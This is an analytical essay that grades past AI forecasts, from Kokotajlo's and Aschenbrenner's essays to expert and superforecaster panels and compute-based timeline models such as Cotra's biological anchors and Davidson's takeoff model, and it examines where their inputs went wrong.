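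Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that developers would create useful AI agents by training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He expected AI to play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. That date was too late, because an AI system called Cicero played the game well in 2022, though he recalls that its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. He was right that agents would arrive, but those of 2025 came from training on mathematics, programming and web research. He admits he should have done some rough arithmetic on video games, which are expensive for AI systems to process and would bring in little extra revenue.

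Kokotajlo said he made his forecast by looking at existing technology and asking, "What's the obvious next step once you've got this?" A system that predicts text can be trained to write it as a chatbot. A chatbot can be trained to write at length before answering and to search the web. After that, several such systems can divide up a task and check each other's work. He based the systems' growth in size on trends in the work of Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI from computing power. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the years.

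He recalled this five years later, but the essay supports his account because it presents the steps in the same order. The method predicts the order of events but not much about how long each step takes, which fits a record of getting the order right more reliably than the dates. It also works best where engineers can build the next step. It is less suited to predicting what governments and political movements would do with AI, since their next steps were never obvious in the same way.

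### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay in June 2024 with many more numbers than Kokotajlo's. He argued that the computing power used in training grows about 3.2 times a year (half an order of magnitude) and that better algorithms contribute a similar yearly gain (Aschenbrenner, 2024). From these and other improvements, he concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

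Two gradings from 2026 overlap substantially. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis for *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026). *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) appeared in June.

| Forecast | Harris, March 2026 | Two-year scorecard, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains in ability | Test scores broadly as predicted, but no "shocking leap" | On track |
| Enormous spending on infrastructure | Ahead of the forecast | On track, exceeded |
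| Openly released models fall behind | Missed | Wrong |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year | Not quite as high | Behind, no formal verdict |
| American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Behind, deadline still ahead | Open |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved | Open |

The agreement between Harris and the June scorecard is weak support for their verdicts, because the scorecard used Harris's work as evidence and also relied on Claude. The scorecard does improve on Harris by stating what would change each verdict. For example, it would reopen the verdict on openly released models if they fell more than about 18 months behind the best private ones for two generations in a row. The AGI verdict depends on whether AI has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, but the scorecard doesn't yet define that phrase.

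Readers questioned the choice and wording of claims in both gradings. One told Harris that the essay's central claim was an arms race between America and China, and that there was no sign of one. Harris replied that the grading had underemphasised the subject and added a section on it. A reader of the June scorecard objected that openly released models could thrive while private companies kept a valuable lead. The author conceded that these were separate claims and that the second might still be unresolved.

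Some claims may be impossible to check for years. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted a prediction that America would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but successful spying is secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against the prediction.

Harris originally called the revenue forecast Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted a run rate (a year's revenue at the current pace) of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader called Linch replied that being off by less than a factor of two "doesn't seem that bad", particularly as it wasn't yet April. Harris agreed and softened the wording, a change mentioned in the comments but not in the post.

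Linch was right about the deadline. When a quantity grows quickly, a forecast that is much too high can be only slightly early. According to the newsletter *the 600b ai cloud bet just got bigger*, Microsoft's AI business passed a run rate of $37 billion after growing 123% in a year. At that pace, $60 billion becomes $100 billion in about eight months.

Neither Harris nor Linch stated whose revenue they meant. A reader's summary of the essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, puts the forecast at $100 billion for a single big technology company. Microsoft's $37 billion fell short of that by a factor of 2.7. For spring 2026, the two-year scorecard lists about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic, and its author considers the forecast behind schedule by any count.

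If the reader's summary is right, the forecast was further off than Harris and Linch assumed. At 123% annual growth, Microsoft would need about 15 months to get from $37 billion to $100 billion. The figures for Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to roughly $80 billion, which is still short of $100 billion, and some of that money may be counted twice. So whether the error is less than a factor of two depends on whose revenue counts, and a grader should decide that before looking up the figures.

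Aschenbrenner predicted technology better than politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by May 2026 most of his technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course. For instance, he had described systems that would use far more computation to think about a problem, and OpenAI released one within months. But he had expected America to tighten its controls on chip exports, and it loosened them. Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars he called for, and the leading AI companies had not merged into a national project, though some of those deadlines are still ahead.

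Kokotajlo's grader also had the impression that his technical claims did better than his claims about society. In the State of AI Report's analysis of its forecasts from 2018 to 2024, research forecasts scored 63% and geopolitical forecasts 38%, although only four forecasts were geopolitical. These records are all small, but together they give some reason to trust such forecasters more on technical developments than on government responses.

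### What a hit rate leaves out

A forecaster can get a high score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The State of AI Report makes this point about its own 57% score, since many of its forecasts were of unlikely events. A score of 54% on surprising claims could show more skill than 90% on safe ones. Rating each forecast's difficulty helps, but graders usually do this after learning the outcome, when what happened seems more predictable.

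The claims in a scenario also depend on one another, like the linked questions in a forecasting contest, because Kokotajlo wrote his history of 2022, assumed it was true, then wrote 2023, and so on. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If *n* claims have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 35 claims and a correlation of 0.2, which is only an illustration, that is about 4.5. The standard error on Kokotajlo's 54% would then be about 24 percentage points instead of 8. It would be a mistake to rank him above or below another essayist because of a ten-point difference in their scores.

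Most of these claims also came without probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. A score of 54% would show overconfidence in someone who was 90% sure of each claim and underconfidence in someone who was 30% sure. Kokotajlo told Collier that reality was closer to his story than even he had expected, which suggests underconfidence, but he wrote down no numbers at the time. A story made of likely claims can also be unlikely as a whole. If 35 independent claims each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 2.5%. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that did come with a probability, a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning systems would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so the forecaster's Brier score on that question is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

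A scorecard for one essay also doesn't show how its author did relative to other forecasters. Kokotajlo anticipated this in 2021, when he challenged future critics of his judgement to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written that year. The challenge is fair, but few people write such stories, and two authors rarely make claims about the same things. A proper comparison requires many people to give probabilities for the same questions at the same time.

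## What did panels of experts and superforecasters expect?

Since 2016, several panels have each asked many people the same set of questions. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2022. Steinhardt's 2021 contest used paid forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in past tournaments). Since 2025, it has also run a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey the website ran around the end of 2024 about the year ahead.

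The table lists the main forecasts that have resolved or seem to have. Each is a median or combined forecast, except where the table gives the chance of an event.

| Panel | Participants | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | When AI can write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Researcher survey, 2022 | 740 machine-learning researchers | The same | 2025 | 2023 |
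| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Paid forecasters on Hypermind | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| | | Best score on MMLU (exam questions) by June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Persuasion Tournament, June–October 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | Score reached on MATH | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Happened |
| | | Score reached on MMLU | 7.2%, 25% | Happened |
| | | Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1%, 43.5% | Happened |
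| | | Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3%, 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI Digest survey, November 2024–January 2025 | 421 respondents, mostly from its own audience | RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| | | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| | | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| | | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
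| | | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| | | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP, 2025–26 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| | | When AI beats superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Probable parity in July 2026 |
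| | | AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Experts 60% | Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026 |

### The surprises of 2022

Steinhardt's contestants underestimated the scores on MMLU and MATH, and both results fell in the far tail of their forecasts. The blog Planned Obsolescence notes that they had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

Steinhardt would have done worse than the contestants. He thought they expected too much progress on MATH and was surprised that they predicted a score above 50% by 2025. A system passed 50% in 2022. He also believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The typical researcher would therefore probably have been even further off, although hardly any had written down a forecast.

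The contest's design explains only part of the error. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range contestants could enter, so some may have looked more certain than they were. But Lifland, who took part, later thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without this limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

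Forecasts for the second year were more accurate, though mostly those from outside the Hypermind panel. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH, a little below Steinhardt's median, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of his forecast. He judged the combined Metaculus forecast slightly better than his own. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the advances in two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

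Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check that too. Most of the improvements he had listed did happen, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger systems on more data. The rules also excluded one method that would have raised the MATH score by about ten more points, because its developers had used training data that wasn't allowed. With those points, the score would have been somewhat above his median instead of just below it.

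The Persuasion Tournament produced a larger record, with 38 of its 172 questions resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given the four AI results in the table an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

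If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the real one, they should average about 50% over many questions for a well-calibrated forecaster, because outcomes would land above the forecast's median as often as below it. Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four results, although four are too few to measure calibration, especially since they all depended on the same progress in language models.

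The superforecasters' first forecasts on MATH were lower still. At about the time Minerva reached 50.3%, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better at this stage simply because they had already heard about Minerva.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply reluctant to predict change. For example, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better results on AI therefore don't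 necessarily show better judgement. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that continued the current trend, and their accuracy had no clear connection with their views about long-term risks.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but discussion was less reliably useful. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, considered this a massive underestimate and expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's report said that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The question stays open until 2030, but the forecast will be right only if costs stay low for the rest of the decade.

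### The survey that seemed about right

Grace's 2016 survey appears to have done much better, although its forecasts extended years ahead. She asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened and found six errors in each direction. He concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

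Alexander's table only roughly supports this count. It shows six milestones that AI reached early, three reached up to a year late, and five that were overdue. His table for the later survey treats two of the six early ones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as not yet achieved. Without those two, the researchers' forecasts look slightly too optimistic.

The researchers' errors followed a pattern. Planned Obsolescence points out that AI progressed more slowly than they expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming. They were too pessimistic about the technology behind ChatGPT and too optimistic about AI doing laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds. These errors balanced out in the total, which shows that a panel can be right on average and still mislead anyone interested in one kind of AI.

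Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and the same rule for choosing whom to invite. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast, and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did. Some had already happened before the survey. For instance, an AI system called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

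ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Respondents may have assumed that a question about something already achieved must mean something harder, but that can't explain their answers on these five, which had not yet been reached.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem, rather than a date. If they had dates in mind, the median date for each milestone should have stayed about the same between the surveys, apart from any new information, and if they had a number of years in mind, it should have moved back by six years. It typically moved back by three. The success of the 2016 forecasts may therefore have been partly luck. If researchers always think that a moderately hard task is seven years away, those who happen to be surveyed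 seven years before AI masters it will look prescient.

Frequent updating doesn't solve this problem. On Metaculus, where users can change their forecasts at any time, the predicted date for one version of "general AI" fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared. It later rose by about 15 years, for no good reason that Alexander could find, then fell sharply again around April 2022.

### How wording changed the answers

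The largest differences in Grace's 2016 survey came from how she asked her questions. She asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2061. She asked others first about particular occupations, and then when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their median answer was 2138, 77 years later than the first group's, although Grace had intended the two questions to be equivalent.

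Even asking for probabilities instead of dates changed the forecasts. When Grace asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images in a certain way, the answer was 2020, but when she asked for the chance that AI would do it by 2026, the answer was 50%. A forecaster who believed the first answer should have given a higher probability for 2026, since AI would have had six more years.

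Alexander thinks many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. A researcher who works on robot arms may never have considered when machines will do every job. This would also explain why asking about individual occupations first made such a difference, because respondents would then have in mind particular jobs that look hard to automate.

Reports of a survey can introduce further errors. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question about whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. The panel predicted what percentage of LEAP members in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid, but LEAP's report described the result as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 30% if they expected 30% of the panel to say it had been rapid.

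The AI Digest survey has a similar problem. Half of its respondents expected "High-Level Machine Intelligence" by 2030. AI Digest defines this as machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, describing the same survey, refers to every task, not just cognitive ones, and assumes that this includes robotics. AI Digest's definition is considerably easier to meet. Such differences matter much less for questions about test scores and revenue, which are the ones that have resolved.

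### Why the forecasts for 2025 missed

AI Digest's respondents came closest on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Epoch AI called the respondents' OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but it later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the error about 13 points. OSWorld's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't fully comparable.

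The median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning system that scored 24%, compared with a previous best of 2%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards were somewhat too high. Hardly anyone could have used the combined forecast before o3, when it would have been most valuable.

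Respondents' largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench. They gave reasons for only some of their forecasts, but those reasons suggest two mistakes. Many wrote that the tasks were hard, without working out what the recent rate of improvement implied. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at breaking into computers might attract scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

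A third problem was out-of-date information. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45% for an existing system. If everyone had added ten points to their forecast, the median would have been 72%, with half the error.

Forecasters can also start from a score that is too high. Some respondents forecasting SWE-bench Verified noted that o3 had scored about 72%. AI Digest didn't count that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. Some respondents also argued that companies train their systems to do well on this test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start rising. These arguments were reasonable, but the median forecast was seven points too high. Flawed problems in the benchmark may have held scores down, although Epoch AI doubted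 this at the time.

The revenue forecast combined an old starting value with an underestimate of growth. AI Digest gave the three companies' combined run rate as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the figure given, whereas it actually grew about 4.75-fold from the true one. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, which we can split into

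1.9 ≈ (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40.

The old figure and the underestimate of growth therefore contributed about equally to the error, assuming that respondents multiplied the number they saw. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the underestimate of growth, because many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. But only 33 people explained their answer to this question, and most of the explanations were vague.

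Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, revenue and a question on public opinion, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal. The figure varied widely between questions, though, and was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Respondents were too confident about revenue, the quantity that surprised them most, where only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome.

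Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects in general. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its systems could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, although in 2025 AI Digest had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Some respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's "high" rating also covers giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Respondents also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

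### LEAP's first results

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys a wider range of people. It reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. It also finds that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is shown by the panel's median alone.

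The clearest result so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

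That probably exaggerates the improvement in AI, however. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A system that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 16% of the time. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the highest score. When many systems take a short test, one of them is likely to score unusually well by chance, and forecasters should have allowed for that.

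The result on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting events, is harder to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that superforecasters were still ahead of every system in October 2025. Even the superforecasters expected to keep their lead until 2028, according to forecasts that LEAP published in February 2026 and that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged that several systems had probably caught up.

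Good Judgment, the company that organises professional superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. This is a good reason to doubt that AI now forecasts as well as the best people. It matters less for grading LEAP, whose question was about the same human score. But a strict grader should wait until AI beats that score, not just matches it.

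LEAP's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, so Alpöge's proof appears to meet the condition, and most of the dispute over credit doesn't affect the result because substantial help is enough. A 60% chance was a reasonable forecast for something that happened, but it happened very early in the forecast period. Spread evenly over the years from 2025 to 2040, 60% would be about 4% a year.

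*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He has a stake in the answer because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he reports that his own figures were too low. His ranking of superforecasters below experts matches the result of the 2022 tournament, which fixed its questions in advance.

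### Did forecasters learn?

AI Digest's respondents did much better than Steinhardt's contestants, but the two groups differed. AI Digest's respondents came mostly from its newsletter and social media followers, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. A similar group might also have done better than Hypermind's forecasters in 2021. It isn't clear that expecting rapid progress helped them, since those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than the rest.

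AI Digest's respondents also had an easier task than some of the earlier panels, because they looked only about one year ahead. The tournament's participants had to predict events up to three years away, and Grace's respondents often had to look further still. Differences in horizon can't explain why Steinhardt's contestants failed, since they looked less than a year ahead. But they were unlucky to answer before Minerva, while many of AI Digest's respondents answered after o3. The forecasts for FrontierMath show how much difference a few weeks can make.

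Forecasters did not consistently improve when exercises were repeated. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH in their second year but made much the same mistake on MMLU. The researchers Grace surveyed did worse in 2022 than in 2016, but only 45 of the 740 had taken part before, so this is weak evidence about whether individuals learn. At the end of 2025, after several years of such surprises, the median LEAP expert still gave a forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro that proved too low within weeks.

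LEAP may eventually provide a better test because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute describes repeating a question from its first survey in 2025 and asking for near-term forecasts of the time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Once enough of these questions have resolved, researchers should be able to check whether individual forecasters who were too low the first time came closer the next.

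## What did the compute-based models get right and wrong?

Most panellists gave a number without showing how they had reached it. Compute-based models derive a date for AGI from a few stated inputs, so when a forecast looks wrong, we can find out which input was responsible. The method has three steps:

1. estimate the training compute that AGI would require with today's algorithms;
2. project how fast developers' effective compute will grow;
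3. find the year in which the second figure reaches the first.

If growth is constant, the last step is a single division:

years = log₁₀(compute required / compute available) / log₁₀(growth per year).

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 10²³ operations. If AGI needs 10³⁵, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. The two best-known models assumed growth of 3.6x a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which would close the gap in about 22 years (12 / log₁₀ 3.6). The actual rate was 10.7x a year, which would close it in about 12 years (12 / log₁₀ 10.7).

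### From Moravec to Cotra

Compute-based forecasts are older than modern AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and expected the largest computers to match it by about 2010. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth in computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Around 2009 Shane Legg, who soon afterwards co-founded DeepMind, gave 2028 as his median date, partly because of the same growth. Moravec's date passed without human-level AI. He had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one takes far more computation.

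Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the cost of training. "TAI" is transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and added a factor of ten because the software of 2020 seemed less efficient than evolution's designs. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the known relationship between size and training data suggested that it would need around 10¹³ pieces of feedback. This gives

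training compute ≈ 10¹⁶ × horizon × 10¹³,

where the horizon is the number of seconds of experience behind each piece of feedback. If a system can learn from feedback every 1,000 seconds, the answer is 10³². If it must wait 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, the answer is 10³⁸. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to short, medium and long versions of this calculation. Another 25% went to three other biological comparisons: the information in the human genome, the computation in one human lifetime and the computation in all of animal evolution. The last 10% was for the possibility that none of these would work. Combined with her growth forecasts, these weights gave a 10% chance of enough compute by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*,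 Cotra (2022) recalled that her own median for transformative AI had been about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036, but she had since moved the median to 2040.

### Adding AI's own contribution

In Cotra's model, people do all the work of improving AI. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, models AI systems taking over a growing share of that work. Better systems speed up research on chips and algorithms, which produces better systems sooner. In the model, investment can also rise as AI becomes more useful.

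Davidson measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could readily automate. His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times more effective compute, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The rise took about eight years with simple growth rates, twelve after he added bottlenecks in research and investment, and five once he also included AI's own contribution. His median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than he got from Cotra's model with the same training requirements. His model allowed for feedback from automation, higher spending on the largest training run, and developers making up for weaker systems by using more compute to run them.

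The feedback is the most important addition and the hardest to test. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that the feedback had barely begun to have an effect, so the record up to then mostly tests the inputs that Davidson shares with Cotra.

Users can change those inputs in an online version described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. If a user raises the compute needed for full automation to 1,000 times Davidson's estimate but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the code lowers the requirement for 5% automation about twelvefold, and investors in the model recognize AI's potential about 2.5 years sooner. A higher requirement for the hardest tasks shouldn't lower the requirement for the easiest ones, but it does here because a formula fixes the whole curve from two numbers. The model's dates for early automation therefore deserve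 less trust than its general account of how progress could speed up.

### The forecasts against the measurements

John Crox, who re-ran Davidson's model in 2025, took his measurements from Epoch AI. The table compares them with Davidson's original assumptions. Each rate is a multiple per year.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson's online model, 2023 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | About 3x until 2025, then 1.4x | 1.9x | About 2.6x |
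| Compute per dollar | 1.3x | Little growth | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Included in the next row |
| Physical training compute | About 4x until 2025, then 1.9x | About 1.9x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x to 1.4x | About 1.3x | About 3x |
| Effective compute | About 5x until 2025, then 2.5x | About 2.5x | 10.7x |

Both forecasters foresaw the enormous growth in spending on AI computing, an achievement that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rightly considers impressive. Cotra expected someone to spend about $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, one of the largest systems released early that year, cost about $400 million to train, so her forecast may have been somewhat high. By contrast, participants in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost under $200 million.

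*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* finds that spending made the most difference to the resulting dates, but leans towards ignoring the tournament's spending forecasts because those for 2024 and 2030 already looked so wrong. Replacing Cotra's spending figure with the superforecasters' would have made her model worse.

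Cotra was also right about some of the work AI would do. In July 2020 she thought systems trained with short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour. Her examples, which included customer service, routine programming and research assistance, were well chosen, but nobody has measured the 5%.

Modest errors in a yearly rate become large when they compound. Over five years, spending that grows 2.6x a year instead of 1.9x ends up almost five times higher, and algorithmic progress of 3x a year instead of 1.3x produces a gap of about 65 times.

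The table also shows why two sources disagree about the old growth rate in effective compute. Crox gives 2.5x a year, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 3.6x. Crox took his figure from the settings of the online model, in which cheaper hardware contributes very little. Adding Cotra's 1.3x for hardware would raise his figure to about 3.3x.

The rest of the difference probably depends on which years one averages over, because neither model has a constant growth rate. In a simplified version of Davidson's model, effective compute grows 5x a year at first and 2.5x a year later, once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips they devote to their biggest training run. Cotra's forecasts slow down in much the same way. At 2.5x a year, effective compute takes 30 years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, eight years longer than at 3.6x.

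### One study of image classifiers

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper measured how much compute it took to retrain six image classifiers, released between 2012 and 2019, to match AlexNet, the breakthrough system of 2012. The best 2019 system needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x a year.

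She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, arguing that researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. In the passage quoted by *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she admitted, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

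Her adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% comes from the 1.7x she started with, which was already far below 3x. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this gap to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, whereas much more remained to be found at the frontier. Some evidence of this was available in 2020, since Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems.

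The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, equivalent to about 2.8x, 3x and 4x a year, although the highest is a guess by Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher figure by tracking the fall in compute needed to match a level of performance already achieved. A commenter on that post objected that newer systems are more likely to have trained for the tests or seen the questions. Newer systems also use more compute when answering, which makes their training look more efficient.

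Putting 60x into the formula would be a mistake. Together with 3.6x growth in physical compute, it would close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about five years, so AGI would have arrived around 2025. Either catching up is much easier than advancing the frontier, or AGI requires far more compute than the example assumes. The first explanation is more likely, because developers who are catching up can copy methods that others have shown to work.

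### Replacing one input at a time

To find out how much each error mattered, we can replace one assumption with its measured value and leave the others alone. For the gap of 12 orders of magnitude, this gives:

| Physical compute | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, 2.8x | Assumed, 1.3x | 3.6x | 22 |
| Measured, 3.6x | Assumed, 1.3x | 4.6x | 18 |
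| Assumed, 2.8x | Measured, 3x | 8.3x | 13 |
| Measured, 3.6x | Measured, 3x | 10.7x | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error. This correction removes more than eight years of error if made first, but about six if made after correcting physical compute, so reporting only one figure can make the same mistake look larger or smaller.

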